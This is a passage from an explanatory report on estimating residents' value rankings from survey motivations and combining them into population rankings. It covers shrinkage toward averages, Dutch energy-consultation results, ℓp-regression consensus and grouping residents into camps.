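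The content of the profiles makes them weaker evidence about values. When DICES had only two shared profiles, one described people with a "high tolerance for offensive language" and the other described people who react strongly to negativity. These descriptions may reflect what people value, but they also describe how readily people call something toxic. In Cronbach's terms, the model may partly be predicting the general level of a person's ratings. A prediction of a resident's value ranking could not rely on that general level, because a ranking depends on how the values compare with one another.

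The profiles influence predictions in sensible ways. When Sorensen and colleagues gave Gemini two profiles and two sets of predicted answers, it matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time. For instance, the profile of someone who believes strongly in individual liberty made "moral" a much more likely answer about choosing not to get a vaccine. The researchers had picked pairs of profiles with very different predictions, which made the matching easier. The result also shows only that the second model uses the profile's content, not that the profile is right about the person.

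The result closest to stated motivations is less encouraging. In a small British dataset, people had explained their opinions in a few sentences, and the researchers trained a model to predict the wording. Past examples improved its predictions, but value profiles did not improve them significantly. Sorensen and colleagues point out that the wording also depends on personal style and that the dataset may have been too small. Still, there is no evidence yet that such profiles can predict a person's reasons as well as their choices.

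### Fitting a model's answers to a profile

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also tested how closely their system's advice reflected users' priorities. With the help of a language model, they wrote 1,501 scenarios in which at least two values conflict, and they selected 152 questionnaire profiles that differed as much as possible. Another model rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed each relevant value, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the user's profile.

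| Information given to Llama 3.1 8B | Spearman correlation with the profile | Quality of reasoning (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values only | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values, plus activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values, plus trained adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 |

"Selected values" means the prompt named the two relevant values that mattered most to the user and any relevant ones the user ranked low. Activation steering changes the model's internal activations to favour a value. The adapters are small trained additions to the model, one per value. Naming a few relevant values worked better than listing all 19, but the software that selected those values also decided which values counted in the score, which probably helped the selected-values prompt do better.

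Fifty-one participants rated, on a six-point scale, how strongly advice expressed the two target values. Naming the selected values in the prompt raised their ratings slightly, from 4.44 to 4.62.

The comparison did not include a prompt with an average profile. If the prompt had named the values that Americans care about most on average, the score might have been well above 0.131, and the difference between that score and 0.372 would be the benefit of knowing the individual's own values. That benefit might be large for these 152 people, because the researchers chose them to be unlike one another. Most users are closer to the average and would probably gain less.

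Poole and Jahanbakhsh also say they did not aim to predict users' choices. Their results show that software can act on a value profile, but not that the profile is accurate or that people make better decisions with advice based on it.

### How much data tailoring needs

The amount of data an individual profile needs to predict better than the population average depends on how much people really differ and how noisy the evidence about each person is. Let V be the variance of people's true scores for a value around the population average, and E the error variance of an individual estimate. Predicting the average for everyone gives an expected squared error of V, while using individual estimates gives E. Individual estimates are therefore more accurate only if E is smaller than V.

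Statisticians can usually do better than either by shrinking the individual estimate towards the average:

shrunk estimate = average + w × (individual estimate − average), where w = V/(V + E)

With the correct weight w, the expected error is VE/(V + E), which is smaller than both V and E. The table assumes that V is 1 and that a single observation, such as one motivation, has an error variance of 4.

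| Observations | Error of the average | Error of the individual estimate | Weight w | Error of the shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With one observation, the individual estimate has four times the error of the average, and it needs four observations to match the average. The shrunk estimate is better than the average from the first observation. The same reasoning applies to questionnaires. If a short questionnaire has a reliability of 0.57, like the 21-item version of Schwartz's, its individual scores have about 75% of the average baseline's error, and shrinking them reduces this to 43%.

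The experiments suggest that a handful of observations can be enough. In the three human datasets of Sorensen and colleagues, up to eight past answers provided 74% to 87% of the information that up to 16 or 32 did. In the experiments of Dobrinoiu and colleagues, performance peaked at ten labelled motivations. But these models had advantages that a council would lack. The model for OpinionQA had trained on about 5,000 other people's answers to the same survey, which is why it could predict so much from a few answers. Dutch participants who wrote motivations averaged fewer than four each, well short of ten.

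Even one past answer improved the predictions slightly. The model had learned from other people's data how much weight to give a single answer, so in effect it shrank its predictions towards the average. The Dutch methods don't do this. Method M, for example, ranks a value that a resident mentioned once above every value she didn't mention, however popular those are among the other participants.

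Shrinking can change a ranking because some parts of it rest on better evidence than others. In the example above, the tailored ranking B > A > D > C > E was right about the order of A and B but wrong about C and D. Suppose the population scores A one point above B and C one point above D, while the person's own data put B two points above A and D two points above C. If four statements provide the evidence about A and B, w is 0.5 and B stays ahead by −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 points. If only one statement provides the evidence about C and D, w is 0.2 and the difference becomes −1 + 0.2 × 3 = −0.4, so C moves back ahead of D. This gives the person's true ranking, B > A > C > D > E. Shrinking won't always correct a ranking, since a person's only statement on a subject may be the one that matters most to them.

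Individual profiles improve predictions most when people differ a lot on the question, the differences are stable, and there are several observations about each person. When a resident has written only one sentence, the average is a better guide to most of her ranking. However, shrinking individual estimates toward the average hides unusual values. Someone who cares more about leadership than anything else, but says so only once, will get a ranking much like everyone else's. Shrunk rankings also understate how much residents disagree, which matters if a council wants to combine them into a policy.

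Whether a council should fill the gaps with the average also depends on what the ranking is for. Doing so makes sense for predicting how a resident will respond to a new plan. It makes less sense for representing her in a consultation, because part of the ranking would then consist of her neighbours' opinions. The software could mark the positions that come from the average rather than from her own words, and ask her about them.

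## Combining individual rankings into a population ranking

A council cannot write a separate energy plan for each resident, so it needs a single ranking of what residents value. The simplest way to get one is to average each value's position across everyone's rankings. Liscio and colleagues did this for every estimation method in the Dutch consultation.

| Method | Average order | Place of leadership |
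|---|---|---|
| C (points only) | Cost-effectiveness > nature > cooperation > self-determination ≈ leadership | Joint last |
| M (counting mentions) | Leadership > cost-effectiveness ≈ nature > self-determination ≈ cooperation | First |
| C, then TB | Cost-effectiveness > nature > cooperation > self-determination > leadership | Last |
| C, then MC | Cost-effectiveness > nature > self-determination > leadership > cooperation | Fourth |
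| MO | Cost-effectiveness > nature > cooperation > self-determination ≈ leadership | Joint last |
| MO, MC, TB (combined) | Cost-effectiveness ≈ nature > self-determination ≈ leadership ≈ cooperation | Joint third |

The sign ≈ means that two averages did not differ significantly, which is weaker than an exact tie.

The same consultation can therefore show that residents care least or most about leadership, depending on the method. A council using method C might conclude that nobody minds who runs the energy transition, while one using method M might decide to appoint someone to run it straight away.

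Averaging the individual rankings did not bring the two methods closer together. If we count ≈ as a tie, the Kemeny distance between their average rankings is 9, while the distance between their rankings for a single participant is 8.0 on average.

### Which errors cancel

People often expect mistakes about individuals to cancel out in a large group. Some do. Suppose that each estimated position is the sum of three parts:

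estimated position = true position + shared bias + individual error

If the individual errors are independent and average zero, their effect on the population average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. With a typical error of 1.5 positions and 876 participants, the average would be off by about 1.5/√876 = 0.05 positions. Adding participants does not reduce a bias that all the estimates share, so a shared bias of half a position would shift the average by half a position.

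The common value-option matrix creates a shared bias of this kind, because it guarantees that method C never ranks another value above cost-effectiveness, or leadership above cooperation. Ten times as many participants would have made the averages more precise, but these two results no more informative. The significance tests don't help either, because they show only that a difference is consistent across the estimated rankings, and a shared bias also produces consistent differences.

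If the labelling software misses every value equally often, the order of the averages will probably stay the same. But if it misses leadership more often than cost-effectiveness, leadership will drop in the population ranking too.

Even the rule that tied values get the highest position they share can change the result. If three residents mention only leadership and a fourth mentions everything except leadership, method M gives leadership positions 1, 1, 1 and 5, an average of 2. The other values each get 2, 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.75, so leadership comes last although three of the four residents put it first. If tied values instead got the average of the positions they occupy, the other values would each average 3.25 and leadership would come first.

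*Inferring Values via Hybrid Intelligence* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) recommends measuring how robust each step, and the process as a whole, is to mistakes. For the Dutch data, researchers could start by recalculating the population ranking with other thresholds for the matrix and another rule for ties. If leadership moved from last to third, the council would know not to rely on leadership's position.

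### What an average hides

An average can also mislead even when every individual ranking is correct. Suppose half the residents rank three values A > C > B and the other half rank them B > C > A. A and B are each ranked first by one half and last by the other, and C is always second, so all three have an average position of 2. The population ranking is then a three-way tie, although no resident ranks the values equally.

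A better formula would not solve this, because the two rankings are exact opposites. The Kemeny distance between them is 6, so any single ranking must be at least 3 away from residents' rankings on average. The council needs to know that there are two camps, which it could learn from the spread of positions, since A and B are always first or last while C's position never changes.

The average also hides disagreement about what a value means. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives the example of two people who both rank security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. A combined ranking will put security first, but the combined interpretation of security may suit neither of them.

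### ℓp-regression

Averaging is one member of a family of methods that differ in how much weight they give to people far from the consensus. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, proposed using the whole family to combine people's values. The method looks for the consensus positions S that minimise

Uₚ = (Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ |Rᵢⱼ − Sⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Rᵢⱼ is the position person i gives to value j, Sⱼ is the consensus position of that value, and wᵢ is person i's weight, normally the same for everyone. The number p, which is at least 1, sets how heavily large disagreements count.

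Suppose three people have one score each, 0, 0 and 1, and the consensus is x. For p = 1, the total disagreement is x + x + (1 − x) = 1 + x, which is smallest at x = 0. For p = 2, the sum 2x² + (1 − x)² is smallest at x = 1/3. For p = ∞, only the largest disagreement counts, and it is smallest at x = 1/2, halfway between the extremes.

| p | Consensus | Average disagreement | Largest disagreement |
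|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

p = 1 gives the median and p = 2 gives the mean. As p rises, the consensus moves from the majority towards the person who disagrees most. With 999 scores of 0 and one score of 1, the mean is 0.001, but the consensus for p = ∞ is 0.5.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian, following earlier work on social choice. Whether these labels fit depends on how dissatisfaction grows with distance. If being two positions away from the consensus is four times as bad as being one position away, p = 2 is the utilitarian choice because it minimises total dissatisfaction. The egalitarian version is based on the largest disagreement over any single value, so it treats a resident who is two positions off on one value the same as one who is two positions off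 on all five.

The name comes from a proof that minimising Uₚ is equivalent to ℓp-regression, a standard problem in statistics that has a fast algorithm. The earlier work could solve only p = 1 and p = ∞. *Finding our common moral values* objects that nobody has studied the method's formal properties as a way to combine value systems. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) proposes balancing several values of p in one consensus, and reports that previous approaches leaned heavily towards p = 1.

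### Results for Dutch residents and European countries

*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 795 rankings estimated from the Dutch consultation with the combined method.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
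| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Positions within 0.05 of each other count as tied. Cost-effectiveness and nature tie for first at p = 1, cost-effectiveness leads from p = 2 to p = 10, and all five values tie at p = ∞. Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduces the largest disagreement from 3 positions to 2 and raises the average disagreement by up to 8%.

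The egalitarian ranking gives the council no information, although it seems like an easy way to include the minority. A value ends up at position 3 whenever one resident ranks it first and another ranks it last. In a large consultation this will happen for almost any value, so the council could predict the complete tie before anyone answered. If an estimation error produced one of those extreme rankings, the error would count as much as hundreds of correct rankings.

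Lera-Leri and colleagues also combined the residents' value-option matrices. For p = 2, each cell of the combined matrix is the share of residents who have a one in that cell. The highest share is 45.2%, for leadership and option 1 (the municipality takes the lead). No cell reaches half, so p = 1 gives a matrix of zeros, which would imply that no value matters to any option.

This probably reflects what people didn't mention more than what they think. The shares add up to about 2.8 ones per person, whereas Liscio and colleagues report that the combined method leaves 15.71. The shares also closely follow the number of times the annotators found each value. The matrices therefore seem to record what each person mentioned, and most of the "majority" against a value would be people who wrote nothing about it.

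In the European example, Lera-Leri and colleagues compared religiosity with permissiveness in 34 countries, using the share of people in each country who say religion is important in their lives. A share above 0.5 means religiosity ranks above permissiveness there.

| p | All countries equal | Weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
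| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With population weights, the preferred value changes between p = 2 and p = 3. The figure for p = 2 estimates the share of all people in these countries who consider religion important. The figure for p = 3 has no similarly plain meaning, so it would be hard to defend to someone who dislikes the result. At p = ∞, the consensus is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and Czechia (0.22), and neither the weights nor the other 32 countries affect it.

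Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how the consensus changes with p before choosing a value. The plot shows whether the choice matters, but it also lets them pick the p that gives the result they wanted. Fixing p before seeing the rankings would be safer.

### Several group rankings instead of one

If residents fall into camps, a council could give each camp its own ranking. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, did this with the estimates for 876 Dutch participants. Their method works as follows:

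1. Represent each person by a value-option matrix and a set of weights for the values, and set a limit on how far apart two people can be and still negotiate.
2. Link the people who are within that limit of each other.
3. Move each person's position a little towards those of their neighbours, while pulling it back towards that person's original views. The pull is stronger for values the person considers important.
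4. Update the links and repeat until everyone in a connected group has reached the same position.

The number of groups depends on the limit. The strictest limit produced 45 groups, many with only one member, and looser limits produced 8, 3 and 1. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the version with eight groups. They report that people's views were much closer to their group's consensus than to the single consensus from ℓp-regression.

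Some of that improvement is automatic, because eight rankings can always fit a population at least as well as the best single one, and with one group per person the fit would be perfect. The limits also came from the distances between participants, not from asking people how much they would concede.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues used each group's values to rank the six policy options, and becoming a major energy supplier came first in one group and last in another. It was first or joint first in three of the eight groups, although it received the fewest points in the consultation. These groups may be very small, but the paper does not give their sizes. Nor does it compare the derived rankings with the points each group's members gave. That comparison would be an easy test of whether the groups reflect real differences between residents or only errors in the estimates.

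### Rankings with gaps

All these methods assume that each person can rank every value. Liscio and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Pini, Rossi and colleagues for the difficulty of combining partial orders, which leave some pairs unranked. That paper contains both impossibility and possibility results.

Combining rankings pair by pair can produce a cycle even when each person's answers are consistent. For example, three residents might each feel able to compare only two of three values. If one ranks A above B, another B above C, and the third C above A, the combined result puts A above B, B above C, and C above A. Complete rankings can produce the same cycle. Averaging positions would avoid it, but a value that someone can't compare with the others has no position to average.

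Lera-Leri and colleagues note that a version of their distance based on pairs can handle incomplete rankings. The council would still have to decide how to treat the gaps. If it leaves them out, people who can compare two values decide the order for those who can't. If it enters a tie, it records an indifference that those people did not express.

### Individuals first or the group directly

A council that wants only a population ranking could skip the individual rankings and estimate the group's priorities directly, for example by counting how often each value appears across all the motivations. In the Dutch consultation, cost-effectiveness comes first with 509 mentions, followed by leadership (458), nature (433), self-determination (391) and cooperation (307).

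Method M uses the same labels but puts leadership first, probably because 349 of the mentions of leadership concern option 1, so nearly all of them come from different people. Mentions of cost-effectiveness are spread over all six options, and one resident can supply several. Counting all mentions together gives more influence to people who write more. Ranking individuals first gives each person one ranking, which seems fairer for a public consultation, though the council could also count how many people mention each value.

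Liscio and colleagues estimate each person's ranking first because this shows how people differ and lets software ask them about apparent contradictions. Residents can also correct their own rankings, which they couldn't do with their share of an average. Individual rankings also keep minorities visible. In the example with two opposite camps, half the residents prefer each value in any pair. The same would be true if all six possible orders were equally common, so a council that knew only these percentages could not tell two camps from a population with no pattern.

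The minorities that appear in individual rankings may not be real, because errors in the estimates add to the variation between residents and make them seem to disagree more than they do. For example, a resident who appears to care only about leadership may have written just one sentence to explain their choices.

Direct estimation needs much less information from each person. If each of 1,376 residents compared one randomly chosen pair of the five values, each of the ten pairs would get about 138 answers. That is enough to estimate the share of residents who prefer one value over the other, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Nobody would have a personal value profile that could leak. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues argue that their method also protects privacy, because people share data only with their neighbours in the network. But in their experiments anyone could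 connect with anyone, and the method still starts from a full profile of each person.

A short question also makes it easier to reach people who would never write a motivation. *Finding our common moral values* notes that participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend public money, attract few people. About 6.5% of the population took part in Paris in 2023. Abia and colleagues suggest using the values of the whole population to offset the bias in who votes. The Dutch rankings could not do this because they come from participants, who were much more highly educated than the province as a whole. Asking a random sample of residents a short question would give a better basis for the population ranking, and the council could reserve the individual rankings for discussing the results with participants.
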